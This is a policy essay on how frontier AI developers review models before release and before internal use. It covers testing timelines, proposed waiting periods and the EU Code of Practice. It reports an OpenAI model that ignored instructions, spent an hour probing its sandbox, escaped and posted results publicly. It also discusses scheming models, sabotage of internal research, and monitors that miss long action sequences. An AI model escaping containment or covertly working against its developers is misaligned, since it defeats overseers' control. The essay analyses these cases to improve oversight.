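Before any of these frameworks existed, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review major releases. In June 2024 the New York Times reported an account by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, of a test Microsoft started in India in 2022. He said the test used a new version of the Bing search engine that contained the still unreleased GPT-4, and he had heard that Microsoft ran it without the board's approval. The board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, but did nothing to stop the wider launch.

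Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the story appeared, he acknowledged that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later.

Both sides now agree that the test came before the approval, but they differ on how much this mattered. Microsoft's emphasis on the tests being small is reasonable as far as the number of users goes. But the purpose of a small test is to find out how a model behaves with real people, and this one seems to have produced a warning. When Microsoft opened the new Bing to the public in February 2023, the chatbot insulted and threatened some users. A reviewer who had been following the Indian complaints might have asked for changes before the release.

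The safety board lacked several parts of a working checkpoint. Microsoft and OpenAI do not seem to have agreed whether a limited experiment counted as a release. Microsoft could give users access to the model without the safety board's approval. The safety board approved the test after the fact, which showed Microsoft's engineers that they could skip the review with little consequence. Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), adds that an OpenAI director learned of the missed review from an employee, after a long meeting of OpenAI's board at which Altman had not mentioned it.

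Labelling a release "experimental" can have a similar effect without breaking any rules. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model, but it didn't publish the model card, its summary of safety results, until mid-April. The company told TechCrunch that it had tested the model for safety and would publish the card once the model was generally available. Its framework at the time also tied safety case review to general availability. There is no sign that Google skipped a required review. But a hacker can misuse an experimental model just as well as a finished one, so outsiders' first access is a better trigger for review than the product's label.

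### From six months to a few days

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Testers had about six months with the model, according to the Financial Times, and one told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities only came to light two months into the work. The test in India took place during this period, so a long review does not help if a partner can launch early.

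In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date of 13 May 2024. One employee said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. A member of the Preparedness team acknowledged that the schedule had been tight and said the company was rethinking its approach. OpenAI's spokeswoman denied that it had cut corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful for staff. Both accounts can be true, because staff can run every test on the list and still have no time to look into an odd result.

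The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that OpenAI's safety staff had nine days to test GPT-4o, worked up to 20 hours a day and could not double-check their results. The first results, from incomplete data, suggested that the model was safe enough to deploy. A later analysis found that it exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's opinions. The newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the work, and the finding may be less serious than it sounds. OpenAI's August 2024 safety report rated GPT-4o a borderline "medium" for persuasion, and the company's rules at the time allowed it to release a model rated medium, so a slower review would probably have cleared it as well.

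The order of events is more worrying than this result. OpenAI chose a launch date one day before Google's annual developer conference. By the time the Preparedness staff had their results, a refusal would have meant cancelling a public event and letting a competitor get that week's attention. JPMorgan's model reviewers were in much the same position in 2012.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, and that some testers had less than a week with o3, which was about to be released. Eight people familiar with the testing told the newspaper that the checks had become less thorough. A few days later OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, and The Decoder, an AI news site, mentioned these reports in its coverage.

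The drop from six months to less than a week somewhat overstates the change. The six months for GPT-4 included work on the model's behaviour as well as tests for dangerous abilities, and GPT-4 was a larger advance than most of its successors. Reviewers already know a good deal about a model that only slightly improves on one people have used for months. But o3 was a new kind of model, trained to reason at length before it answered, and it came out when OpenAI was writing that its systems would soon be able to create "meaningful risk of severe harm".

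### How good the companies' replies are

OpenAI's main reply is that much of the testing is now automated. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company can improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests have to keep pace. Experts still do deep dives to check that the automated tests measure the right things. The reply has considerable merit, because a computer can test a model on thousands of tasks overnight, while six months of manual testing can easily include weeks of waiting for someone to write a script.

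However, automated tests can only find what people thought to test for. The abilities that testers found two months into their work on GPT-4 presumably had no ready-made test, or they would have turned up sooner. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding new ways to get more out of the model.

The tests themselves may also be unreliable. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a paper that Anthropic published on 13 November 2026. According to the paper, a model may refuse a harmful request but give the same information after several follow-up questions, which a test with one question would miss. Companies often use another AI model to grade the answers, and such graders can overlook harmful details or favour models from their own developer. A grader might also mark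 an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even though harmful instructions follow. Automated tests are still useful, but somebody has to read a sample of the transcripts, which takes time.

Faster tests also don't reduce the time people need to debate what the results mean. If an automated suite finishes on Monday and the launch is on Wednesday, the advisory group has a day or so to read the reports, question the testers and decide whether to oppose the chief executive. A developer could halve its testing time and still have a worse review if it made the launch earlier by more than the time it saved.

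The companies' second reply is that they start testing before the model is finished. The Financial Times quoted a former OpenAI employee who objected to testing an earlier snapshot and releasing a later one. OpenAI answered that the snapshots were practically identical to the models it launched. Outsiders cannot check this, and it can be true of one release but not another. A fairly small change in training can alter behaviour in ways that matter. In April 2025, soon after the report, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users.

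Some differences between the tested and released versions are deliberate. To find out what a determined attacker could get from a model, OpenAI tests a variant that rarely refuses, which may require training a separate model. This is sensible because testers can't learn from a refusal whether the model can explain how to build a weapon. The released model has refusals, filters and monitoring, and OpenAI has to show that these safeguards work.

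A test of dangerous abilities on a snapshot from three weeks before the launch is probably still informative, particularly if the model scored far below the threshold. If it scored just below, three more weeks of training might push it past the threshold. Evidence about safeguards such as refusals and filters depends much more on the exact version, since developers often adjust them in the last weeks before a launch. A reasonable rule would accept earlier evidence about abilities if the margin is wide, but require safeguard tests on the final version. The record should identify every snapshot tested and the one released, so that an internal auditor can compare them later.

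### What 2026 adds about review time

Little information is public about review times in 2026. The main developers publish long reports on their test results, but they do not regularly publish when reviewers received the final version. The closest thing to a public timeline is for Astra, an OpenAI model with strong hacking abilities. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some work earlier that month because of Astra's possible cyber capabilities. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* announced that the company had gathered more evidence and run more tests, and that the model had reached Critical, OpenAI's highest danger level.

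OpenAI took between two weeks and a month to move from a warning to a firm conclusion about one kind of danger. The Hugging Face attack was recent and gave it strong reasons to be careful, so this is poor evidence about ordinary launches. But it gives a rough idea of how long a serious answer takes when a model is near a threshold, and it is roughly two to four times as long as the week that GPT-4o's testers reportedly had.

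OpenAI has also changed how it describes the trade-off. On 18 November 2026 it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, on controls from training through to release. According to a summary by the Chinese news site IT之家, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the company now requires safety cases, with stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. It accepts that this will slow its releases, but expects to proceed with more confidence. In 2025, by contrast, it presented automated testing as the way to keep up with faster releases. The new position is a statement of intent, and the release dates of the next few models will be better evidence of whether OpenAI's practice has changed.

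The pressure to launch continues. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general's allegation of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". No court has tested the allegation yet.

Developers could settle much of the argument about deadlines by publishing, for each major release, the date reviewers received the final version and the date it went on sale. This would take almost no effort. A short interval would not prove that a review was bad, but the company would have to explain it.

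### More time, and what it costs

If a company's written rules give reviewers at least 14 days with the final version, an executive can't quietly shorten the review without breaking them. But the rule is hard to apply when reviewers find a flaw on day 12 and engineers fix it on day 13. Restarting the 14 days gives engineers a reason to leave small flaws alone, and reviewers may hesitate to mention them. If the count continues, the company releases a version that nobody has fully reviewed.

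A workable compromise would be to restart the review period only for changes that the reviewers judge large enough to require a new review. The engineers could then correct a filter on day 13 with a short retest, while another week of training would start a new period.

A minimum period also shortens a developer's time in the lead. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that the lead among models changes hands about every seven weeks. If a model would have led for exactly seven weeks, launching it 14 days later would cut its time in first place to five weeks, assuming rivals keep to their plans. A 30-day delay would cut it to 19 days, less than half the original time. Customers do not all switch whenever the ranking changes, so revenue would probably fall proportionally less, but an executive would still have reason to resist the delay.

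Review delays each release but does not have to slow progress. A company that always takes 30 days can release as many models a year as before, each a month later, if its researchers keep working on the next model during the review. The comparison with seven weeks also assumes that the whole period is idle. A developer has to prepare its servers, write documentation and brief customers before a launch, and it can do much of this while the reviewers work. It cannot keep changing the model, however, and this is probably the real sacrifice, since the last weeks of adjustment can visibly improve a product.

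A company could also keep the standard review period short and give a reviewer the right to postpone the launch. OpenAI's rule against filibusters has a reasonable purpose, because advisers who could delay a launch indefinitely would have a veto without being accountable for the consequences of the delay. A limited right avoids most of this problem. For example, the chair of the advisory group might be allowed to postpone a launch once, by up to ten days, if they sent written reasons to the board's safety committee the same day. After that, the chief executive could go ahead, or the committee could step in.

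Even this small power would move the chair slightly towards the first line, so the company should define its scope and the route of appeal in advance, as the EBA asks of banks. A chair who depends on the chief executive for reappointment might still never use the power, so the post would also need some protection, such as a board vote on who holds it.

Gathering evidence earlier is, in some respects, the easiest way to improve reviews under deadline pressure. Reviewers who have followed a model through training know where it was weak and can spend the last days before release on what has changed. OpenAI's framework already allows the company to review a snapshot during development if the risks justify it. In November 2026 the company went further and signed agreements with four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will work with its internal models and systems.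 According to ITPro, the groups can get access to snapshots, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

Some of this work will be closer to a first-line role than a second-line one. Goodfire, for instance, will analyse models during training to help find faults, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. That may make the models safer, but it is help with building them and cannot replace a review. Early access also means that staff and outsiders spend time on snapshots the company later abandons, and each additional person with access to unreleased models adds to the risk of a leak. Reviewers still need to examine the final version, so early evidence is not a substitute for time at the end.

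Companies acting alone will always worry that a rival won't wait, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have accounted for this in their frameworks. If another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided it confirms the facts, publicly acknowledges the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic goes further and now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy promised a pause whenever the company could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

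In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a common review procedure led by the United States. According to Business Standard, developers would at first share their models voluntarily up to 30 days before release, and Hassabis thought this could become mandatory later. Reviewers would test for cyberattacks, biological threats and attempts by AI agents to get past safety restrictions. The rules would apply to open and closed models from any country, but exempt startups and universities whose models are not at the frontier.

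If every leading developer waits the same 30 days before release, their models come out in the same order and no developer loses much of its lead. This is the best argument for a common rule, and it does not apply to a minimum period that one company adopts alone. The rule would help most with models whose weights the developer publishes, because the developer cannot recall the copies if an outside reviewer finds a problem after release.

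The proposal has weaknesses in its voluntary form. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer that hands over its model two days before launch would still count as taking part. The reviewers would also need some power to act on a bad result, or at least a promise from developers to wait for the results. Hassabis wants the tests updated every quarter, which is sensible because many companies have to prepare for them. But if the lead changes every seven weeks, two new leading models could appear between updates, and the second might have abilities that the tests do not cover. Reviewers would need permission to add their own tests, and time within the 30 days to design them.

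## Review before internal use, 2025 to 2026

A 30-day review before public release, such as the one Hassabis proposes, does not stop a developer from using the model internally in the meantime. Staff usually get a new model weeks or months before customers do. They find faults that testers miss, and the model speeds up their work. By the time a release review begins, the model may already have written part of the code that trains its successor.

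### What a release review misses

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made the basic case for review before internal use in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). It accepts that tests before release can prevent many harms, but argues that unreleased models can also be dangerous because insiders can misuse them, the models themselves can behave harmfully, and their weights can be stolen. METR wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, test for dangerous abilities sooner, and focus more on security throughout development.

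Internal models may also have fewer safeguards than the versions customers get. Researchers often work with variants that rarely refuse, because they need them to test dangerous abilities. *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, warns that a malicious employee could direct an unrestricted model to mount a large cyberattack, or get a model to hand its weights to a foreign government. An engineer's copy of a model may also have permission to change code and start experiments, whereas customers reach the model through an interface that the company controls.

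Some of that code goes into the next model. According to Transformer, OpenAI increased the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold in six months, and Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June 2026. A capable model with bad aims could do a lot of harm here without breaking out of its environment. It could bury an inconvenient result or steer researchers towards a dead end, and staff might take this for an ordinary mistake. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation that published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, calls a model "scheming" if it covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers don't share. It considers using a scheming model for AI research one of the main routes to losing control of AI.

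*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post in AI Futures Notes by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, goes further, arguing that if a misaligned model fully automates AI research, it determines its successor's goals, so a review of the successor before release will probably come too late. This seems right for a model that can do the research alone, but too strong for the models of 2026. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI could not yet build its successors without human intervention, though it might be able to in the near future. While people still direct the work, they have some chance of noticing that a tool is giving them bad results.

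The simplest argument for reviewing models before internal use is that a checkpoint at public release misses any model the company never releases. This argument doesn't depend on scheming. Apollo expects that companies may release fewer of their best models, because keeping them private gives an advantage over competitors, and that some models may only ever be used inside the company.

The trigger for an internal review should depend on what the model can access as well as how many people use it. There is a reasonable argument for a lighter review inside the company, since a few hundred vetted employees can misuse a model in fewer ways than millions of customers can. But the number of users matters less when the concern is the model's own behaviour.

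Apollo defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Under this definition, a model that customers can buy is not internally deployed even if it also runs the company's training pipeline. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) deliberately choose a different definition, which covers any model that does privileged work inside the laboratory, such as conducting AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. Their definition is a better trigger for a checkpoint, because a released model that gains permission to edit training code would then need a fresh review.

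### Apollo's team and board

In April 2025, Apollo proposed that companies extend their safety frameworks to internal use and test models for scheming before staff get access. If a test finds a problem, the company would need suitable safeguards in place before they do. These tests check how a model might act against its own developer, whereas many release tests check what a malicious customer could get it to do.

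Companies would also write policies on who may use which model and for what. Apollo suggests tiers of access based on need and possibly security clearance. Before deploying a model internally, a developer would write a system card describing the model's abilities, test results and safeguards, and share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. It would also agree on emergency procedures with governments in case these measures failed.

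A new Internal Deployment Team and a new Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would run the process. These are the testing team and oversight board in the approval sequence described earlier. Once staff have access, both bodies would also enforce the safety framework and usage rules through technical monitoring and human review.

Apollo drew on industries that handle biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, because harm there can also spread quickly and be hard to reverse. Those industries restrict who may handle a dangerous substance in the laboratory, long before anyone sells it. The comparison supports reviewing internal use, but tiers of access are harder to maintain at an AI company, because almost every engineer has a plausible reason to want the best coding model, while few chemists need a particular toxin. If managers approve most requests, the tiers will soon exclude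 few people.

In 2025 Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, warned that internal models could manipulate safety research, put exploitable flaws in code or corrupt the training data of later models. According to Charnock and colleagues, who cite this work, its recommendations include regular reporting and outside evaluation or oversight bodies.

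IAPS has since proposed what a report should contain. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues ask that whenever developers internally deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model, they write a risk report arguing that it is safe to deploy. They wrote the guide mainly for companies' evaluation and safety teams, and designed it to satisfy the legal reporting duties in California, New York and the EU. Companies would give indicators of insider threat mainly to regulators, in confidence, because publishing them could help the insiders.

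Requiring a report for each model is useful because somebody has to write down why the company thinks it can go ahead. But a company can deploy the model before finishing the report, unless a rule requires the report to be finished before anyone gets access.

| Proposed role | Main task | Closest line |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Deployment Team (Apollo) | Tests the model, prepares the evidence, opens access | Second line when it tests, first line when it opens access |
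| Internal Deployment Overseeing Board (Apollo) | Challenges the evidence, writes the rules, approves access | Second line, with a first line power to decide |
| Evaluation and safety staff who write risk reports (IAPS) | Argue that internal use is safe | First line if they work for the model's builders, otherwise second |
| Regulators and outside auditors who read the reports (IAPS) | Judge what the company has told them | Outside the three lines |

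The last column is not from Apollo or IAPS, but applies the IIA's definitions and Schuett's test. Nobody in the table belongs to the third line, since even Apollo's board approves individual models. A company that adopted both proposals would still need internal auditors.

Apollo's team both gathers the evidence and makes the model available, so delays count against its own work. The board's separate decision is meant to correct for this, but, as at JPMorgan, reviewers need enough time and evidence to use their power. The board could ask for tests that the team did not choose, or send a few of its own members to read transcripts.

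### Two models at work before release

Claude Mythos Preview is an example of a long internal period. AI Futures Notes dates its first internal deployment to 24 February 2026, and Maheshwari and colleagues put it at least six weeks before Anthropic announced the model. About four months after February, Anthropic had still not released it to the public. Reviewers of public releases would have had no decision to make about the model during that time.

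Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that Mythos was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". They also cite Anthropic's report that its staff had a mean fourfold productivity gain from using the model. The figure is self-reported, and individual productivity does not translate directly into the pace of AI progress, but even a much smaller gain would give managers a strong reason to keep the model in use. The dates don't show whether anyone reviewed the model before staff got access to it, or how long any such review lasted.

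Mythos had advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks. Letting staff use such a model while keeping it from the public makes sense if the main worry is what outsiders would do with it. If the worry is what the model itself might do, this order is less reassuring, because the company gives the model access to important systems before releasing it to customers. The two worries need different tests, and passing one is little evidence that the model would pass the other. AI Futures Notes tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training, because it did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe.

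The other case shows what a review before internal use can miss. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had withdrawn an unreleased model because of safety concerns. The company later restored it to internal use. According to Transformer, this was the model that had attracted attention in May for its mathematical ability, and it had ignored instructions to keep its benchmark results private. OpenAI says the model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment it ran in. It found one, got out and uploaded the results to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up after failing to find a weakness.

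A ten-minute test can easily miss a model that keeps trying for an hour. Comparing the new model with its predecessors might also have reassured a reviewer, since the earlier models stopped when they ran into the same barrier. According to OpenAI, many safety controls judge one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user about sensitive ones. When a model works alone for hours or weeks, no single step may reveal the purpose of the whole sequence. A checkpoint for such a model should therefore require some tests that last as long as the jobs staff plan to give it.

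OpenAI could withdraw the model, but the results were already public. Restoring a withdrawn model probably deserves at least as much scrutiny as the first approval, because the company now knows of a specific way the model or its safeguards failed. Someone other than the engineers who wrote the fix should check that it works.

By November 2026, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from sandboxed research to internal deployment for employees' practical work, and another before external deployment. It also monitored all internal deployments that used tools, a change it made after the Hugging Face incident in July. This is much closer to an internal checkpoint than anything in OpenAI's 2025 practice described above.

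The arrangement is still vague about who decides what gets reviewed. OpenAI's decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from the board's safety committee. A company could read "may" as covering only difficult cases. If the people who want the model judge which cases are difficult, they also control whether the second line sees them. The research stage also includes some use of models in sandboxes, so unless OpenAI says which work counts as research, engineers could use a model for months without reaching the review.

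Outsiders have also started to check internal use. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. At OpenAI, the first assessments by the four outside groups cover training and internal use. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for Apollo, which will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether hard tests can draw out such behaviour, whether models attempted it during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

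Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish claims from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to them or Apollo can establish them independently. Zvi welcomes the work but thinks it falls short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Still, whether models attempted subversion during internal use is a good question for outsiders, because answering it means checking the company's monitoring against what happened.

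### Rules that fix a waiting period

A company under pressure can shorten a review, so some proposals set the length in advance. Anna Wang, who posts as annawang, published the most specific version, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, on 11 November 2026. Under her preferred rule, a developer may not use a snapshot internally, except for safety tests, until a set number of calendar days after it files the snapshot's hash with an auditor. A legislature would set the number, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90.

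A hash is a short string calculated from a file, in this case the model's weights. The same weights always give the same string, and changing even one weight gives a different one. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the string. The auditor can therefore establish later which version the developer filed, and when, without holding a copy that could be stolen.

The developer would take snapshots throughout training and file a hash for each one it might want to use. Training would continue during the wait, because further training of a snapshot's own weights doesn't count as internal use. She considered also blocking the training of the next snapshot, but decided against it because developers would then take fewer snapshots for testing, and improvements in methods would accumulate during the pause and could all go into the next run.

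The rule applies to a family of models once any of its snapshots is substantially more capable than the last model that completed a wait. Models below a minimum level of ability are exempt. Comparing every version with the same earlier model is a clever choice, because a developer could otherwise avoid a new wait by making twenty small improvements and claiming that each was barely better than the one before. A developer that wrongly claims an exemption would face a penalty, which she does not specify.

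In an emergency, the auditor could let one named snapshot out early, but only to respond to a particular incident. Her example is a newly trained model that could counter a harmful one already causing damage. A legislature or standards body would then confirm or revoke the permission. This exception is sensible, but it makes the auditor a decision-maker, so a separate body would have to assess later whether each exception was justified.

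*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, suggested a much longer lag. Under the rule annawang quotes from it, only AI that finished training at least nine months ago could conduct or assist AI research. Her own rule allows time to test a particular model. The nine-month rule would keep the AI used to build AI behind the frontier, and give people longer to learn how a model behaves before it helps make another. It would not restrict staff who use a new model for accounting or customer support.

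The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days and said that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time. The company had also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to include speed limits of this kind, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, and broader limits on the pace of AI development.

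Ten days, at most eight of them business days, is short by the standards of release testing. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days are appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025 and spent three of those weeks on evaluation. If staff want a model for week-long jobs, testers who see a problem at the end of the first full run have three days left to investigate it. Wang expects the wait to grow because problems with long tasks, memory and groups of models take longer to appear.

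### What each rule would allow on 1 December 2026

To compare the rules on a particular date, suppose that all of them had been in force throughout 2026 and that every clock starts when a developer finishes a snapshot and files it. The first model is the initial version of Mythos Preview, which we assume Anthropic filed on 24 February, the day it went into internal use. The second is Claude Fable 5.2, which Zvi's *AI #195* described in mid-November as a recent release. The third is an invented snapshot that Anthropic files on 25 November.

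| Rule | Latest filing date that qualifies on 1 December | Mythos Preview, first version | Fable 5.2 | Invented snapshot, 25 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days, all internal use except safety tests | 21 November | Allowed | Allowed | Barred until 5 December |
| 14 days, work on future models only | 17 November | Allowed | Allowed if filed by 17 November | Barred from that work until 9 December |
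| 90 days, all internal use except safety tests | 2 September | Allowed | Barred unless filed by 2 September | Barred until 23 February 2027 |
| Nine months, AI research only | 1 March | Allowed since 24 November | Barred from AI research, probably until summer 2027 | Barred from AI research until 25 August 2027 |

Under the nine-month rule, Anthropic's researchers would have been able to use Mythos only a week earlier, after customers had started using Fable 5.2. OpenAI would be in the same position with GPT-6.2 Astra, which also came out in November. If the rule applied to every developer, a research team at another company could not use Fable 5.2 for AI research either. But it would be hard to tell whether a customer asking for help with training code was on such a team.

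The 10-day rule would hardly affect models on this list by December. It would matter in the first days after training, when a developer knows least about a model and its staff most want to try it. As worded, the rule covers internal use but not public release, so a developer could in theory sell a model on day five that its own engineers could not use until day eleven. A legislature would probably want the same wait for both.

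### Objections to waiting

Developers would lose some research time by waiting. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. The loss depends on how much the new model would speed up research compared with the old one, which staff can keep using. Suppose that existing models double the speed of research and a new one would raise it to 2.2 times the unaided speed. A 14-day wait would then lose 2.8 days of unaided work, which the laboratory could make up in little more than a day with the new model. A 90-day wait would take about eight days to make up.

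Under a nine-month lag, research runs about a quarter slower while the rule lasts than it would without the rule, if the older models speed it up only by a factor of 1.6. The AI Futures Project and Amodei intend part of this slowdown, because they want people to have time to understand one generation of models before it builds the next. Researchers who think faster progress will bring large benefits sooner will object to that aim, whatever the waiting period. Amodei's answer to milder critics is that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

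Safety researchers would also lose the help of the new model. The rules could exempt safety research, but much work can pass for it, including training improvements that make a model both more obedient and more capable. AI Futures Notes concedes that internal use may help a developer assess whether a model is aligned. It proposes using the model first in settings where less is at stake than in AI research, which would provide much of the same evidence with less danger.

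The worry about rivals is harder to answer. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, argues that no company wants to be the first to hold back, because its rivals would gain investors and researchers as well as customers. Anthropic went first with its 14 days, so the claim is not true without exception. But it chose less than a quarter of the minimum it recommended for everyone, which fits well with a reluctance to hold back alone. A legal rule would put domestic competitors on equal terms but would not bind foreign ones.

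Internal waits are also harder to enforce than release dates, because competitors can see a launch but not which model an engineer uses at work. The hash shows that a developer filed a snapshot, but it can't reveal snapshots the developer never filed, so the auditor would need access records from the company's computers and a way to check that they are complete. Internal auditors do this kind of work routinely, though a competitor would probably trust an outside firm more.

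Some of the worry about an internal wait assumes that it delays public release. If developers test the model during the wait anyway, release may come no later than before. AI Futures Notes argues that delaying only the public release can do harm, because it widens the gap between what the company can use and what everyone else can see. It tentatively recommends such delays only if developers slow internal use too. For models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, it would prefer public release to come before the model does any AI research internally. This would give outsiders an early chance to find problems, but it would also expose the public to misuse before the company has had much experience with the model. The author is far from confident about whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

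Repeated filings are a more practical problem. A developer that changes its model every day has a new hash every day, and each one starts its own clock. This doesn't defeat the rule, because a company that files daily can still let staff use a model that is always 10 days old. But reviewers can't examine ten new versions in ten days, so most versions would become available without being examined. An alternative in Wang's post is to start the clock from any earlier snapshot that is similar enough to the one the company deploys. This reduces the work but gives the developer a reason to call every version similar.

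A reasonable compromise would be to require full tests on one snapshot and a shorter comparison with that snapshot for later ones. As with release reviews, the second line would decide which changes require full tests again.

The line between safety testing and internal use may be the hardest to draw. A good test of a coding model gives it realistic work in a realistic environment, so the work it produces may be useful. An engineer could have the model fix a real bug, call it a safety test and keep the fix. Banning realistic tests would prevent this but would also make testing much less informative, particularly for a model that behaves badly only in long tasks.

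A better rule would restrict how the results are used. Testers could run any task in an isolated copy of the company's systems, but nobody could put the resulting code or data into a real product or training run until the wait ended. Reviewers could relax this for a harmless result. An auditor would compare the test logs with the company's code, which is easier than judging whether an engineer's purpose was really safety.

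Even if a developer keeps to every boundary, a fixed wait only delays access. If a test fails on day nine and no one can refuse access, the model still goes into use on day eleven. Apollo's board can refuse access but has no fixed number of days to decide. The two proposals could be combined fairly easily. The team would file the hash and start its tests, the board would get at least 10 days with the evidence, and access would begin only after the wait had ended and the board had approved it.

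## Legal duties and internal audit of the checkpoints, 2025 to 2026

Apart from Anthropic's own 14-day period, the waiting periods for internal use are still proposals, and most of them need legislation. The rules already in force instead require developers to write down how they manage the most serious risks, follow what they have written, and justify some of their decisions to a regulator or the public. These rules do not require a fixed waiting period, but some of the duties come close to a checkpoint.

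### The EU's rule on whether to proceed

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. The duties started on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks. In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply. The Code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks it may indicate what the rest of the world will come to expect of developers.

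The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, drafted by independent experts, contains the rules that matter for checkpoints. It covers "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks, mass manipulation and loss of human control. A company that signs the Code may proceed with the development, sale or use of a model only if it has determined that these risks are acceptable. "Use" includes the company's own use, so the rule applies to training runs, internal deployment and public release. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company has to add safeguards and assess the model again before proceeding.

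The company sets its own criteria for "acceptable", within limits. For the main risks, it must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin, because testers may have missed some of the model's capabilities and users may find ways around the safeguards.

Early decisions can rest on much less evidence. Signatories must do a full risk assessment only before they put a model on the market, or when something material changes afterwards. Until then they can rely on lighter tests, such as automated ones, at "trigger points" that they choose. These could include the first use by staff or a training run passing a certain amount of computing, but the Code requires neither. The most relevant evidence for the decision to start a run is probably the signatory's forecast of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest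 tier any of its models has reached. Signatories must make this forecast and give their assumptions, and a reviewer could compare it with the plan for the next run.

A signatory needs to find the risk acceptable before its staff use a model internally, but staff may then use the model for months before the full assessment is due. If the company never sells the model, the full assessment may never be due.

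Public release has the most detailed rules. By the launch date, the company must give the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies the decision, describes how the company made it, and lists the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. If a company acting in good faith first supplies an interim version with its reasons for proceeding, the AI Office can let it deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. The regulator may then not see the full test results until three weeks after customers get the model. A developer that deliberately makes a material change to a released model must finish a new assessment before shipping the change. The 20 business days that miclchen quoted for review are an example of what is appropriate for most evaluations, so a company with a good reason could take less time.

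### Who does what under the Code

The Code also divides responsibility in a way that follows the three lines closely. Signatories must assign four tasks, and the Commission presumes that they have done this properly if they fill the roles as follows:

- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees the management of systemic risk.
- Executives who run research or product development own the risks, and pass parts of the responsibility down to the managers under them.
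- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the work, and must not also be responsible for research or products.
- A head of internal audit, or someone similar, gives the board assurance, with the help of an internal audit function "or equivalent" and outside auditors where appropriate.

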